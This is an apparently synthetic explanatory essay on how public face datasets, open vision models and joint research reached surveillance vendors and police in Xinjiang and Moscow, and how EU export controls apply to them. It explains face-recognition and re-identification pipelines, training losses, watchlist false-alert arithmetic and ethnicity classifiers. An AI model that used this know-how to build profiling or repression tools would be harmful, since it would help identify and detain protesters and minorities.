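# The spread of open AI research into repressive state surveillance, and the record of export controls

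## What does it mean for open research to reach state surveillance?

Open research in artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the papers, source code, datasets and trained models that anyone may read or download. Much of it deals with finding a person in a picture, recognising a face, following someone down a street or sorting what people write, and police forces and intelligence agencies want the same abilities. Some published work has ended up in systems that states use to watch, sort and punish people. Governments have tried to keep surveillance technology from abusive buyers by requiring export licences for it, but these licences control sellers, and a state can read a published paper without buying anything.

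The word surveillance has a neutral sense and a critical one. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) defines it broadly as gathering, extracting or attending to data that someone can connect to other persons. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, prefer a definition that requires actual or potential harm, coercion or domination. The neutral sense is more useful for tracing where research goes, because the critical one assumes what the evidence ought to show. A railway's platform cameras and a secret police force's phone taps both count as surveillance in the neutral sense, and whether either harms anyone is a separate question.

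### What researchers publish

A paper describes a method and reports how well it performed. A skilled reader can rebuild the method from the description, but this takes time, and published code saves much of it. A dataset is a collection of examples from which a model learns, often with labels added by hand. One example is MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of face photographs that Microsoft released. Weights are the numbers that training produces inside a model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model at once and adapt it with a little further training. A model whose weights are published is called "open-weight".

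These forms of publication save a surveillance company very different amounts of work. Engineers working from a paper may still need months of development, while those who download good weights may only have to fit the model into a product.

### What a surveillance system does

*Recent Advances in Video Analytics for Rail Network Surveillance*, a survey of railway security, lists what a working surveillance system needs besides sensors: recording and monitoring equipment, video analytics, communication networks and storage. Open research matters mainly for the analytics, the software that turns camera footage into information about people. Most of that software comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video.

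Detection means finding each person in a frame, usually by drawing a box around them. Papers tend to call this "object detection", though the objects are often people. Myra Cheng, a co-author of the Kalluri study, told 404 Media for its article *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this usage dehumanises people "quite literally". Because of this usage, anyone who searches the literature for "surveillance" will also miss a good deal of relevant work.

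Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next to trace a person's path, which breaks when the person walks out of view. Person re-identification reconnects the path by comparing the clothing, build and posture of someone on one camera with those of people on other cameras and picking the most likely match, without needing to identify the person. *Crime forecasting*, a review of machine learning in policing, describes a multi-camera system that detects, represents and recognises people, as officers do on a stake-out. *Imagining machine vision*, a study of the Chinese industry's imagery, transcribes a promotional video in which CloudWalk, a Chinese machine vision company, lists person re-identification alongside face recognition and crowd counting.

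Identification attaches a name to a face. A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The system then compares the face on camera with every face in a gallery of named photographs and reports the matches that score above a threshold. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *f* and the gallery holds *N* other people, a search yields about *N* × *f* false matches on average. With *f* at one in a million and a gallery of ten million, that is ten wrong people per search. Police therefore gain a lot from better models, which make fewer false matches. But a model cannot identify anyone without the gallery, which the state supplies, typically from identity-card or passport photographs.

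In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a policy paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2025) divide communications surveillance tools into those that work through the telephone or internet network and those that break into a device. Network tools include lawful interception systems, which let a network operator hand over a user's communications when the authorities ask for them, and network surveillance systems, which collect traffic in bulk as it passes. Agencies store and analyse what they gather in monitoring centres. Device tools include IMSI catchers, which imitate a mobile phone mast to draw data out of nearby phones; forensic systems, which retrieve what a phone or computer has stored; and spyware, which gives its operator remote access to a device without the owner noticing.

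Collected traffic is of little use until someone can search it. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) describe internet surveillance systems that index traffic by "hard selectors", such as a person's name, email address or phone number, and map who is in contact with whom. Sorting people by ethnicity, religion or politics can produce, in the Council's words, a "comprehensive human and social mapping of a country". The traffic also contains far more text than any staff can read, but software that classifies, translates and summarises text lets a small office work through it. The same software works on public posts. Published language research is relevant to this kind of software, and lately so are open-weight language models.

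### From a publication to a person harmed

Several organisations usually stand between a published paper and the person whom police stop, detain or threaten. A surveillance vendor takes published work, adds its own data and engineering, and makes a product. An installer, often a different firm, wins a public contract, mounts the cameras and connects the product to the state's databases. A police unit loads a list of wanted people, sets the threshold for an alert and decides how officers respond. Surveillance can also harm people whom officers never approach. Kalluri and colleagues point to the finding in surveillance studies that the possibility of being monitored is enough to cause fear and self-censorship.

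Real chains vary, since a police research institute can download weights without going through a vendor, and a vendor can do its own installing. Tracing is possible in principle because each handover adds something the publication lacked and leaves its own kind of record: patents and technical papers at the vendor, tenders and contracts for the installation, manuals and logs in the police unit, and court files or testimony afterwards. Outsiders see few of these records. Garcia and Katirai judge that tracing a technology directly to an end product is often not viable without a whistleblower, so researchers use proxies such as patents, military contracts or, in Garcia and Katirai's own case, conference sponsorship.

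### Five grades of evidence

The claim that research "powers" surveillance can rest on very different kinds of evidence. For example, suppose a university group releases Heron, a model that matches images of the same pedestrian from different cameras, along with its paper, code, training images and weights.

1. Citation: a vendor refers to the work. Its patent for a camera system lists the Heron paper among the references. Somebody at the firm has probably read it, though patent examiners add references too, and the invention may use nothing from it.
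2. Training: the vendor trains on the material or builds with it. Its engineers publish a paper in which they report training on the Heron images. That proves use in the laboratory, and firms try many things there that they never sell.
3. Product: the vendor ships something that contains the work or depends on it. A licence notice in the manual names the Heron code, or an outside engineer takes the software apart and finds the weights. Who has bought it remains unknown.
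4. Deployment: a state body runs the product. A police department's contract names it, and an acceptance report confirms that it works on four hundred cameras. A tender asking for re-identification would fall short of this, because a tender shows only what a buyer wants.
5. Harm: the deployment injures someone. A court file shows that officers used a Heron match to follow a woman home from a vigil and then detained her for having attended.

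In 2020, the Israeli face-recognition company AnyVision, which later took the name Oosto, sponsored an open contest at a computer vision conference to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. According to Garcia and Katirai, the company labelled the images and offered prizes of €1,000 and €500, and 151 participants sent in more than 1,800 entries. AnyVision's clients include Israeli authorities, and its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Garcia and Katirai conclude that even fairness research can become a weapon. Their account includes no record of any contestant's method entering an AnyVision product, so the link between the contest and the company's surveillance is an inference. They may well be right, though, because a company that watches Arab communities has an obvious interest in accuracy on darker skin.

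The large quantitative studies sit low on this scale. Kalluri and colleagues took the more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020 and collected over 23,000 patents that cite them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained certain indicator words. Among papers that any patent cited, the share with at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. They also read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2025. The citations are convincing evidence of where inventors look for ideas, but they provide little evidence of which inventions anyone built.

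Garcia and Katirai's dataset covers 469 companies and institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found documented surveillance work at 15% and military work at a further 29%. About a third of the companies involved did not advertise this work. These findings concern the companies rather than particular papers, and the researchers acknowledge that the data show correlation and cannot establish causation.

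Even a complete record of the links between Heron's publication and the detention of the woman at the vigil does not show how much the publication mattered. If two other free models would have matched her equally well, or if the police already had her phone's location, Heron contributed little to her detention.

### Which uses are repressive

Officers could use the Heron product to find a missing child or to detain a mourner, so repression has to be judged by how the product is used. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the European Union's law on exporting items with both civil and military uses, has suitable wording. It concerns items that are or may be intended for use in "internal repression", "serious violations of human rights", or serious violations of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect people in war.

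Under the Council's guidelines, internal repression includes torture, summary executions, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major violations of human rights. Widespread or systematic violations regularly count as serious, and a single violation may also count if it affects the person severely enough. Surveillance that restricts rights can still be lawful if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose such as public security, and is necessary and proportionate.

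These criteria describe acts and don't mention a form of government. That is a merit, because owning surveillance tools distinguishes governments very little. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* describes a typical urban police department as using closed-circuit television, aerial cameras, phone tracking, number-plate readers and face recognition every day. Elections don't rule out abuse either. Bromley and Maletta cite a 2023 European Parliament inquiry that found governments inside the EU using spyware against critics and opponents. The Council does tell exporters to look at the past record of the buyer and of the country. A bad record is evidence of what the buyer will probably do with the product, but a serious violation by a government with a good record still meets the test.

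### How export control works

Export control means that certain goods, software or know-how may leave a territory only with the state's permission. A control list defines these items by their technical features. The EU's list ranges from nuclear reactors to telecommunications equipment and incorporates lists agreed by groups of states, including that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members adopt changes by consensus. To export a listed item, a company applies to its national authority for a licence and states the item, the buyer, the destination and the intended use. The authority may refuse the licence or attach conditions. An individual EU licence covers one exporter and one end-user and lasts up to two years.

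An export control list covers only the items it describes. Bromley and Maletta mention reports of companies selling tools for extracting data from devices that needed no licence because the tools fell below the listed technical standards. A catch-all control closes part of this gap by requiring a licence for an unlisted item based on its intended use or user. By SIPRI's account, EU law had three catch-alls before 2021, covering weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 added one for cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems.

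That definition fits spyware much better than street cameras. The Council's guidelines exclude cameras that film public spaces and treat face recognition as a possible case that needs careful examination. Bromley and Maletta report that most states have been unwilling to control tools of overt surveillance at all, which they take to include face recognition and social media analytics. Much of the open research that most plainly concerns watching people therefore contributes to the products that surveillance controls cover least.

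An end-user control restricts exports based on who the customer is rather than what the product is. Suppliers need a licence to provide items under US jurisdiction to organisations on the US Entity List, often including items that would otherwise need no licence. Bromley and Maletta note that other countries would call some of these prohibitions sanctions.

Much of what matters in AI crosses borders without a physical shipment. Export lawyers call this an intangible transfer, and EU law treats it as an export. Examples include emailing controlled software abroad, making it available online to people outside the Union, and describing controlled technology to them over the telephone. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's plain-language summary, lists researchers among those who can be exporters. Enforcement is difficult because downloads don't pass through customs. States have not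 yet settled how the controls apply when a customer only uses software on the vendor's servers.

Publishing research changes how export controls apply to it. The general notes to the EU list exempt technology and software "in the public domain", and they also exempt basic scientific research from controls on technology transfer. Material is in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on its further dissemination, so copyrighted work can qualify. The Heron group can therefore post its paper for anyone to read, including police researchers in any country, without asking permission. A vendor that adapts the model and sends the result privately to a foreign police force is an exporter, and whether it needs a licence depends on the list, the customer and what the vendor or the authorities know about the intended use.

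## How did public datasets reach surveillance vendors?

Surveillance vendors obtained public face datasets by downloading them, as everyone else did. Much of the proof comes from papers in which the vendors' own engineers named the data they had used. Adam Harvey, an American researcher in Berlin, gathered thousands of these papers, so outsiders know a good deal about how datasets reached vendors' laboratories but much less about what happened afterward. In Moscow, by contrast, there is ample evidence of what the police did with a vendor's software, but the vendor used public data mainly to test and advertise it.

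### Why a model needs many photographs of one person

A face-recognition model learns from examples which pictures should get similar lists of numbers. One common training method, the triplet loss, takes three photographs at a time: an anchor *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. If *d* is the distance between the numbers for two pictures and *m* is a safety margin, the penalty for each triplet is

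max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*).

Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, which reaches zero when the stranger is at least *m* further from the anchor than the second picture of the same person is. With only one photograph of each person there is no *p*, and the model cannot learn which differences to ignore. A set of *k* photographs of one person gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 matching pairs, so three photographs give 3 pairs and a hundred give 4,950.

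The photographs also have to vary. *Who's using your face?*, a 2019 Financial Times investigation carried by the Irish Times, reported that the biggest obstacle to accurate recognition had been faces that were partly hidden, in shadow or covered by clothing, because computers had learned from posed, front-facing portraits. A state's passport files consist largely of such portraits, with few for each citizen. They are good for searching but much less useful for training. Pictures from the web show the same person at different ages, from different angles and in bad light.

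Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) chose celebrities for *MS-Celeb-1M* because the web holds many pictures of them with names attached. Their team at Microsoft released about 10 million images of 100,000 people, with the faces cropped. The largest earlier public set, CASIA-WebFace, had about 500,000 images of 10,000 people, while Google was training privately on 100 to 200 million images of 8 million people. Guo and colleagues wanted to narrow that gap for researchers outside the big companies.

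*Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017), from the University of Washington, describes a dataset of 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people, taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The dataset favoured many people over many pictures of each, with an average of seven pictures per person and a minimum of three. Software grouped similar faces within each Flickr account, without hand labelling, on the assumptions that nobody appears in two accounts or twice in one photograph. Groups that were too small were discarded. Some algorithms trained only on this dataset did about as well as others trained on huge private collections. This is good evidence that a public dataset can give a company real ability in face recognition, although the evidence comes from the people who built the dataset.

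### What a benchmark adds

A benchmark is a fixed test with a shared method of scoring. The first MegaFace test, described in *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015), measured how often an algorithm could use one photograph of a person to find a second photograph of them among up to a million strangers. Algorithms that succeeded more than 95% of the time on an older test, equivalent to searching among about ten strangers, succeeded only 35% to 75% of the time with a million.

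A firm that hopes to search the faces of a whole city needs to know which of those figures applies to its product. Without a common test, it would have to collect a million faces itself and obtain its rivals' software to compare them. A good public score also helps with sales. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman open their paper by saying that someone who wants the best face-recognition algorithm has no way of knowing which one is "better to implement or buy". So a vendor can gain from a benchmark without training on any of its pictures.

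Harvey (2021) argues in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* that test data shape a model as well as training data, because developers respond to the scores. This is true of a team that repeatedly tests and adjusts its model, but much less so of one that submits a finished model once.

### How citation tracing works

For each dataset, Harvey's project, first called Megapixels and later Exposing.ai, gathers the papers that cite it from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, checks whether each one used the images, and maps the users by their authors' institutions. By 2019 he had collected more than 300 face datasets and about 5,000 papers that cited them. The Financial Times worked with him, contacted people whose faces were in the datasets, and asked the companies and universities for explanations. In *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*, a 2021 summary for the Munich Security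 Conference, Harvey counted 24 million images in 30 datasets. Most of the images came from US search engines and Flickr, and most of the citing research came from China.

His checking step matters because it separates bare citations from the second grade of evidence, training. But the method finds only people who publish. It misses a police contractor that trains a model without publishing, so the totals for each country partly reflect how often its companies publish. Affiliations can also mislead. One paper on matching pedestrians appears twice in Harvey's tables for the Duke University dataset, once under the Chinese company CloudWalk and once under IBM and IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder.

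Citation counts understate a dataset's use because researchers who work with an extension of it may cite only the extension. Papers also almost never report whether a firm put its model into a product or rebuilt everything on its own customers' footage.

Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the list of people who had asked to download MegaFace. According to Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021), the list includes the Chinese surveillance vendors SenseTime, SenseNets and Hikvision, as well as the Turkish police, Europol, and StilSoft, a contractor to Russian security agencies. Such a list can include organisations that never publish and so cannot be found through citations. But it shows only that they asked for the data, so it is weaker evidence of use than a paper.

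### MS-Celeb-1M and the Xinjiang suppliers

Researchers at Megvii and SenseTime, two of China's best-known vision companies, used the Microsoft images. Three Megvii employees used them in a 2018 paper on straightening faces before recognition, and Harvey lists several SenseTime papers that used them. In one of the SenseTime papers, the researchers trained software to infer traits such as race, narrow eyes, and the size of the nose and chin. That work is more troubling than ordinary face matching because software that sorts faces by ethnic appearance can single out a minority without identifying anyone by name.

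Another SenseTime project used Microsoft's list of names more than its pictures. Microsoft had published a million names, 900,000 of them without images, as targets for future recognition systems. Researchers at SenseTime's joint laboratory with the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched the web for names on the list and collected about 7 million images of 285,000 more people. Microsoft's list saved them the work of compiling names, though anyone could have made one.

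Researchers from the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission, wrote a paper with colleagues linked to Microsoft's Asian laboratory. They used the celebrity faces to work out how a scene was lit. Harvey suggests that this could help three-dimensional face recognition, which is possible, but the work is far from a police system.

SenseTime and Megvii both had business in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, another Financial Times report (published in the Irish Times), describes both companies as suppliers of equipment to officials there. Harvey writes that Megvii announced at a 2017 security fair in Ürümqi, the regional capital, that it would be the official technical support unit for a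 police video laboratory. SenseTime owned 51% of a Xinjiang security venture with Leon, whose cameras the authorities have used to track Muslims, until it sold its stake in April 2019.

The evidence about the dataset shows that companies trained models on it, and separate evidence about the companies shows that their equipment was deployed in Xinjiang. The papers don't show that this equipment contained a model trained on Microsoft's celebrity images, or a model derived from one. The link is plausible, since a company has little reason to keep the best public training set of its day from its product engineers. But a firm with police customers may also have had better-suited images to train on, in which case Microsoft's images would have been only a useful start.

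Harvey's most striking example has the same gap. In 2021 the surveillance research firm IPVM found public documents for a system by Neusoft and Huawei to track foreign journalists in China. Huawei's researchers had trained on MS-Celeb-1M in 2018, and Harvey found 798 journalists among the faces in the dataset. This evidence shows that Huawei's laboratory learned from the dataset and that the authorities wanted a system to track journalists, but it doesn't show that the journalists' pictures in the dataset helped to build that system. To look for particular journalists, a system needs photographs of them to match against, and the state can take those from visa applications. Microsoft took the dataset's website down in 2019, but copies were already widespread.

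### DukeMTMC and tracking across cameras

The Duke dataset shows people's whole bodies in motion. In March 2014 researchers at Duke University in North Carolina filmed a busy part of campus with eight cameras for 85 minutes and marked the paths of about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that the university's ethics board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space", with data available only on request. The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the dataset on a public website.

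Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised and said that he had never worked on face recognition and had wanted to study how objects move in video. This is a fair description of his field, but it does little to answer the criticism, because person re-identification works without a clear view of anyone's face, which makes it attractive to the police. Harvey notes in his *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset* (2021) that the dataset's creators published a follow-up study in 2017 on tracking social groups and named surveillance of crowds and gatherings among its applications.

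*Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2017), by a Megvii team, gives the fullest account of what a vendor did with the footage. The team built a system that detected people, represented each person's appearance as numbers, joined the detections into paths within each camera's view, and merged paths from different cameras when the numbers were close enough. They trained the re-identification network on seven public datasets, including an extension of the Duke footage, and the detector on a public set of everyday photographs and private data.

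The Megvii system scored 83.2 on the easier Duke test, against 82.0 for the next best, and 74.0 against 68.5 on the harder one. The score measures both how well a system finds people and how well it keeps track of who is who. The software assumes that a person reappears within a minute, because that held on the Duke campus, and it allows one person to be on two cameras at once only for three particular pairs of cameras. A city would need its own rules, but the network's ability to tell pedestrians apart would transfer much more easily.

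SenseNets, a Chinese company that sold face recognition and crowd analysis, took part in research that used the Duke images. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), who came from SenseNets, SenseTime and the University of Sydney, wrote *Attention-Aware Compositional Network for Person Re-identification* with funding from SenseTime. Their model estimates a person's pose, masks out the background, and gives less weight to blocked body parts. They mention searching for missing children and elderly people, and tracking suspects, as uses. They trained the model on Duke images of 702 people and tested it on images of 702 others. Its first guess was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an earlier method.

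A test on cameras the model had never seen was more informative. Xu and colleagues trained the model on ten public datasets, not including Duke's, and tested it on a separate collection called SenseReID. Its first guess was right only 41.4% of the time, which beat the earlier record of 34.6% but was still too low to satisfy a police force. Public footage taught the model something general about telling people apart, but a vendor would still have needed pictures from the customer's own streets to make the product work well. The Duke footage was therefore one of several useful sources, and others could replace it.

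SenseNets had worked with Chinese police, and a Dutch security researcher discovered that it had left a database open to the internet, as Li reported in the South China Morning Post. The company had been tracking the movements of more than 2.5 million people. There is solid evidence that SenseNets deployed its technology and, from the paper, that the Duke images were used for training. Without a record connecting that training to the deployed technology, the Duke case stays at the second grade.

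Duke spokesman Michael Schoenfeld told the Duke Chronicle that the university had no way of knowing how people used the data. Harvey verified 143 Chinese citations, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The users he lists in China include Hikvision, CloudWalk and two military universities, and those in the United States and Europe include the Department of Homeland Security. As Harvey says, the technical purpose was the same everywhere, but these organisations' customers differ in what they do.

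### MegaFace, NtechLab and Moscow

The name MegaFace covers two collections, and confusing them makes the Russian case look stronger than it is. The 2015 collection was a test in which an algorithm searched through a million photographs of strangers. The training set of 4.75 million faces, from 3,311,471 Flickr photographs, came later. SenseTime also funded MegaAge, a dataset derived from MegaFace for research on estimating people's ages. Funding a dataset is a stronger connection than citing one, and it shows that the company wanted to be able to estimate ages, but it doesn't show whether age estimation from MegaAge ever went into a SenseTime product.

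The Russian start-up NtechLab entered the first MegaFace challenge in autumn 2015. More than 100 groups registered, and five submitted results in time for the paper. On photographs of celebrities among a million strangers, NtechLab's larger model ranked the right person first in 73.3% of searches, against 70.5% for Google's FaceNet. On a second test, which used photographs of the same people at very different ages, NtechLab scored 52.7% and Google 74.6%. In its announcement that December, N-Tech.Lab (2015) said its algorithm had "upstaged more than 100 other systems", including Google's.

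NtechLab continued to use its MegaFace win in its marketing. *Real time planetary scale face recognition system*, a presentation by the company's Artem Kukharenko that the US standards institute NIST hosts, lists the win first among the algorithm's advantages. It also describes FindFace, NtechLab's public service for searching profile photographs on VK, Russia's largest social network. Accuracy fell from 73% with a million photographs to 60% with the full index of 250 million, much as one would expect from the benchmark. Kukharenko wrote that Russian police were already using FindFace, and that officers in the Udmurt Republic had found a suspect through VK in more than half of their cold cases. That figure is a sales claim, but the police were interested in the service.

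Biometric Update's *Facial recognition startup to cover Moscow's CCTV network*, citing the Guardian, reported that FindFace's maker, NtechLab, was finalising an agreement with Moscow's city government about two months after the service opened to the public in March 2016. The city's network had 150,000 cameras. City officials tried FindFace on street cameras at mass protests, beginning with a demonstration led by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 12 June 2017, according to The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology*. An anonymous blogger later published participants' photographs and personal details. During the 2018 football World Cup, the authorities connected about 500 cameras to FindFace Security and detained about 180 people. Biometric Update reports that the contract for the citywide network was worth about $3.2 million, and that NtechLab wrote the software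 from scratch instead of licensing the core of its existing product.

Moscow police's use of the city's cameras is well documented in case files and in the accounts of people they arrested. The rights group OVD-Info, in *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), counted at least 454 people detained after protests in 2021, 363 of them over one rally for Navalny on 21 April. The student Artem Pugachev woke to police at his dormitory door and received ten days' arrest. The judge watched city camera footage that froze as Pugachev turned towards the lens. Police matched another activist, Dmitry Ivanov, with a similarity of 77.87%, although he was wearing a medical mask. The comparison photographs in such cases came from city social cards and from passports, some of which had expired.

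Police and courts rarely admit to using the technology. OVD-Info found face recognition or something like it mentioned in only six lower-court rulings on protest charges that year, so it drew its conclusions from the number of ordinary people whom police traced, percentages printed on screenshots, and what officers told detainees. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* drew on more than 2,000 court cases to reach a similar conclusion, that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police also began to stop people before they could protest. In the metro, officers repeatedly stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in a square with a sign reading "Peace to Ukraine", and told him that the recognition system had flagged him. Under EU law, which considers how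 a technology is used, this counts as internal repression.

Attributing any single arrest to NtechLab is harder. Reuters found that Moscow's system ran on algorithms from three Russian companies and one Belarusian one. The city's IT department said that all four process the same video at once and that a formula combines their results, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022). Metro officers often mentioned a system called Sfera, which uses technology from NtechLab's rival VisionLabs. Reuters could not establish what else was in it. The best evidence specific to NtechLab is therefore the 2017 protest trial and the contract. The Council of the EU evidently found the connection close enough to place NtechLab under human rights sanctions in July 2023, along with the city's IT department and others. Agence Europe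 quotes the Council's charge that those it listed had "misused facial recognition technology to carry out mass arbitrary arrests".

The evidence links NtechLab as a vendor to harm, but it does not show that the company's ability came from MegaFace, because NtechLab trained its winning model on 18.4 million private photographs of 200,000 people. A smaller NtechLab model in the benchmark paper, trained on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, suggests what public data alone could do. The paper labels that collection private, but the same table gives exactly those numbers for the public CASIA-WebFace set, so the two are very likely the same. The smaller model scored 58.2%, about 15 points below the larger one. Some of that difference may come from the design of the models, but most of it probably comes from the extra photographs.

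The MegaFace challenge ranked NtechLab above Google when hardly anyone had heard of the company. FindFace, its search service for VK, and the talks with Moscow followed within half a year, which suggests that the ranking helped, though FindFace was itself a powerful demonstration. The Russian and Belarusian suppliers all took part in another ranking, a US government test programme at NIST, and one of them won $40,000 from an arm of US intelligence. If the University of Washington had never released MegaFace, NtechLab would have lost some early publicity, but it could have looked for another ranking.

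## How did published vision models, code and joint research reach police systems?

A vendor that has collected photographs still needs a network to train on them, a method for training it, and software that finds people in video. Researchers have published good versions of all three with working code, so an engineer can assemble much of a police camera system from free parts. Knowledge has also spread when university researchers wrote papers with Chinese state laboratories or took money from surveillance companies. These collaborations are easier to document than vendors' use of published code, because papers name their authors and companies seldom disclose what their products contain.

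### From a camera frame to an alert

The system first has to find people in the picture. Joseph Redmon developed YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular detector, as a graduate student at the University of Washington. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a network that processes the whole image in one pass. It lays grids of three sizes over the image and predicts three boxes for every cell. Each box has a position, a size, a score for whether it contains an object, and a score for each of 80 kinds of object. On one graphics card, the network processed a small image in 22 milliseconds, or about 45 images a second. By a lenient measure of accuracy, it matched another detector, RetinaNet, in about a quarter of the time. This speed makes it cheaper to monitor many cameras at once. Redmon and Farhadi put all their code online.

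The 80 kinds of object include people but not faces, so a vendor has to retrain the detector on pictures with faces marked or add a second detector. The software then cuts out each face, locates five points on it, and uses them to straighten and scale the crop.

A network then turns the crop into a list of numbers. Developers usually borrow the ResNet design, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) developed at Microsoft Research and described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Deeper networks had been harder to train. In ResNet, each block of layers computes a correction *F*(*x*) to its input *x* and passes on *x* + *F*(*x*), so a block that needs no correction can leave its input almost unchanged. This let the team train networks of up to 152 layers, and a combination of these networks had an error rate of 3.57% on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs. ResNet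 also won contests in 2015 for finding and outlining objects. Engineers often use it as a "backbone", a general-purpose network that they retrain for their own task.

ArcFace is a published way to train such a backbone on faces. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, turn each face into 512 numbers, which define a direction in a 512-dimensional space. Every person in the training photographs also has a reference direction. For one photograph of person *y*, let θ*y* be the angle between the face and that person's reference direction, and θ*j* the angle to the direction of some other person *j*. The penalty is

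−log( exp(*s* cos(θ*y* + *m*)) / [exp(*s* cos(θ*y* + *m*)) + Σ*j* exp(*s* cos θ*j*)] ),

where the sum covers everybody except *y*, *s* is 64, and *m* is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The penalty is small when the face lies much closer to its own person than to anyone else. The margin *m* treats each face as 29 degrees further from its own person than it really is, so training continues to pull that person's pictures together after an ordinary penalty would have faded. The network learns to form tight, well-separated groups even for people it has never seen. Police need this ability because the people on their lists were not in the training set.

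Deng and colleagues trained their main model on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, with 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. On the MegaFace test, it ranked the right person first in 81.0% of searches, compared with 73.3% for NtechLab's winning model of 2015, which was built from 18.4 million private photographs. The figure for Deng's model rose to 98.35% after the team corrected wrong labels in the test. They released the cleaned data, code, trained models and training logs, so anyone could download face recognition that scored higher on MegaFace than NtechLab's 2015 model.

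The last steps need very little computing. For a face *x* from a camera and a face *g* on the watchlist, the system calculates their cosine similarity,

cos(*x*, *g*) = (*x* · *g*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*g*‖),

which is 1 when the two directions are identical and falls as they diverge. If the highest similarity to anyone on the list reaches a threshold *τ*, an officer gets an alert. The percentages on Moscow police screenshots, such as the 77.87% in Dmitry Ivanov's case, are probably rescaled scores of this kind. They do not give the probability that the match is right.

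Suppose a city's cameras capture *P* = 100,000 different people a day, and the police set the threshold so that the system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons (*f* = 0.000001). With *W* names on the watchlist, the system makes *P* × *W* comparisons a day and produces about *P* × *W* × *f* false alerts. Suppose also that one in 500 people on the list passes a camera each day and the system recognises 98.48% of them, the share Deng and colleagues measured at this false-match rate on their corrected version of MegaFace.

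| Names on the watchlist | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 197 | 10,000 |

About one alert in 52 is correct in every row, because a longer list brings in more wanted people as well as more false matches. But with a longer list, officers stop more innocent people, or more officers are needed to check the alerts.

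Police can raise the threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they want. On a test with far more pairs of strangers, Deng and colleagues' model recognised 78.6% of genuine pairs at a false-match rate of one in a billion. At those rates, a list of 10,000 names would produce about 16 correct alerts and one false alert a day. But street cameras give worse pictures than the web photographs in these tests. On a harder set that included video frames, the team reported 95.6% recognition at a false-match rate of one in ten thousand. At that rate, the same list would give the city 100,000 false matches a day, one for every passer-by.

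### Reading ethnicity from a face

An ethnicity alarm works without a watchlist. After the system crops a face, a classifier labels it as, for example, Uyghur or non-Uyghur, and the police get an alert if the label matches the one they selected. Such alarms are inaccurate where the minority is small. If 100 of 100,000 passers-by are Uyghur and the classifier mislabels 1% of faces in each group, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Even the correct alarms single people out only for their appearance.

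Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, gave evidence on these products to the Uyghur Tribunal, an independent inquiry in London. He works for IPVM, the firm that found the documents on tracking journalists. He says that building ethnicity detection is a separate job from building face recognition, and that developers would need thousands of Uyghur faces sorted by hand, which probably takes thousands of hours. He is right that developers need these labelled faces, but they could still start from a published backbone. Open research may therefore supply the general ability to analyse faces, while someone else has to supply the labelled examples used to train the system to detect ethnicity.

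For *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues assembled pictures of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students, 300 in all, at Dalian Minzu University in China. They found that a method that worked well for general face recognition failed to distinguish ethnic groups. A T-shaped region covering the eyebrows, eyes and nose distinguished the groups quite well, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese facial recognition scholar 'ignored questions, went home'*. The Reuters reporter Kirsty Needham noted that the Chinese government paid for the study and that the researchers named border control, customs checks and public security as uses.

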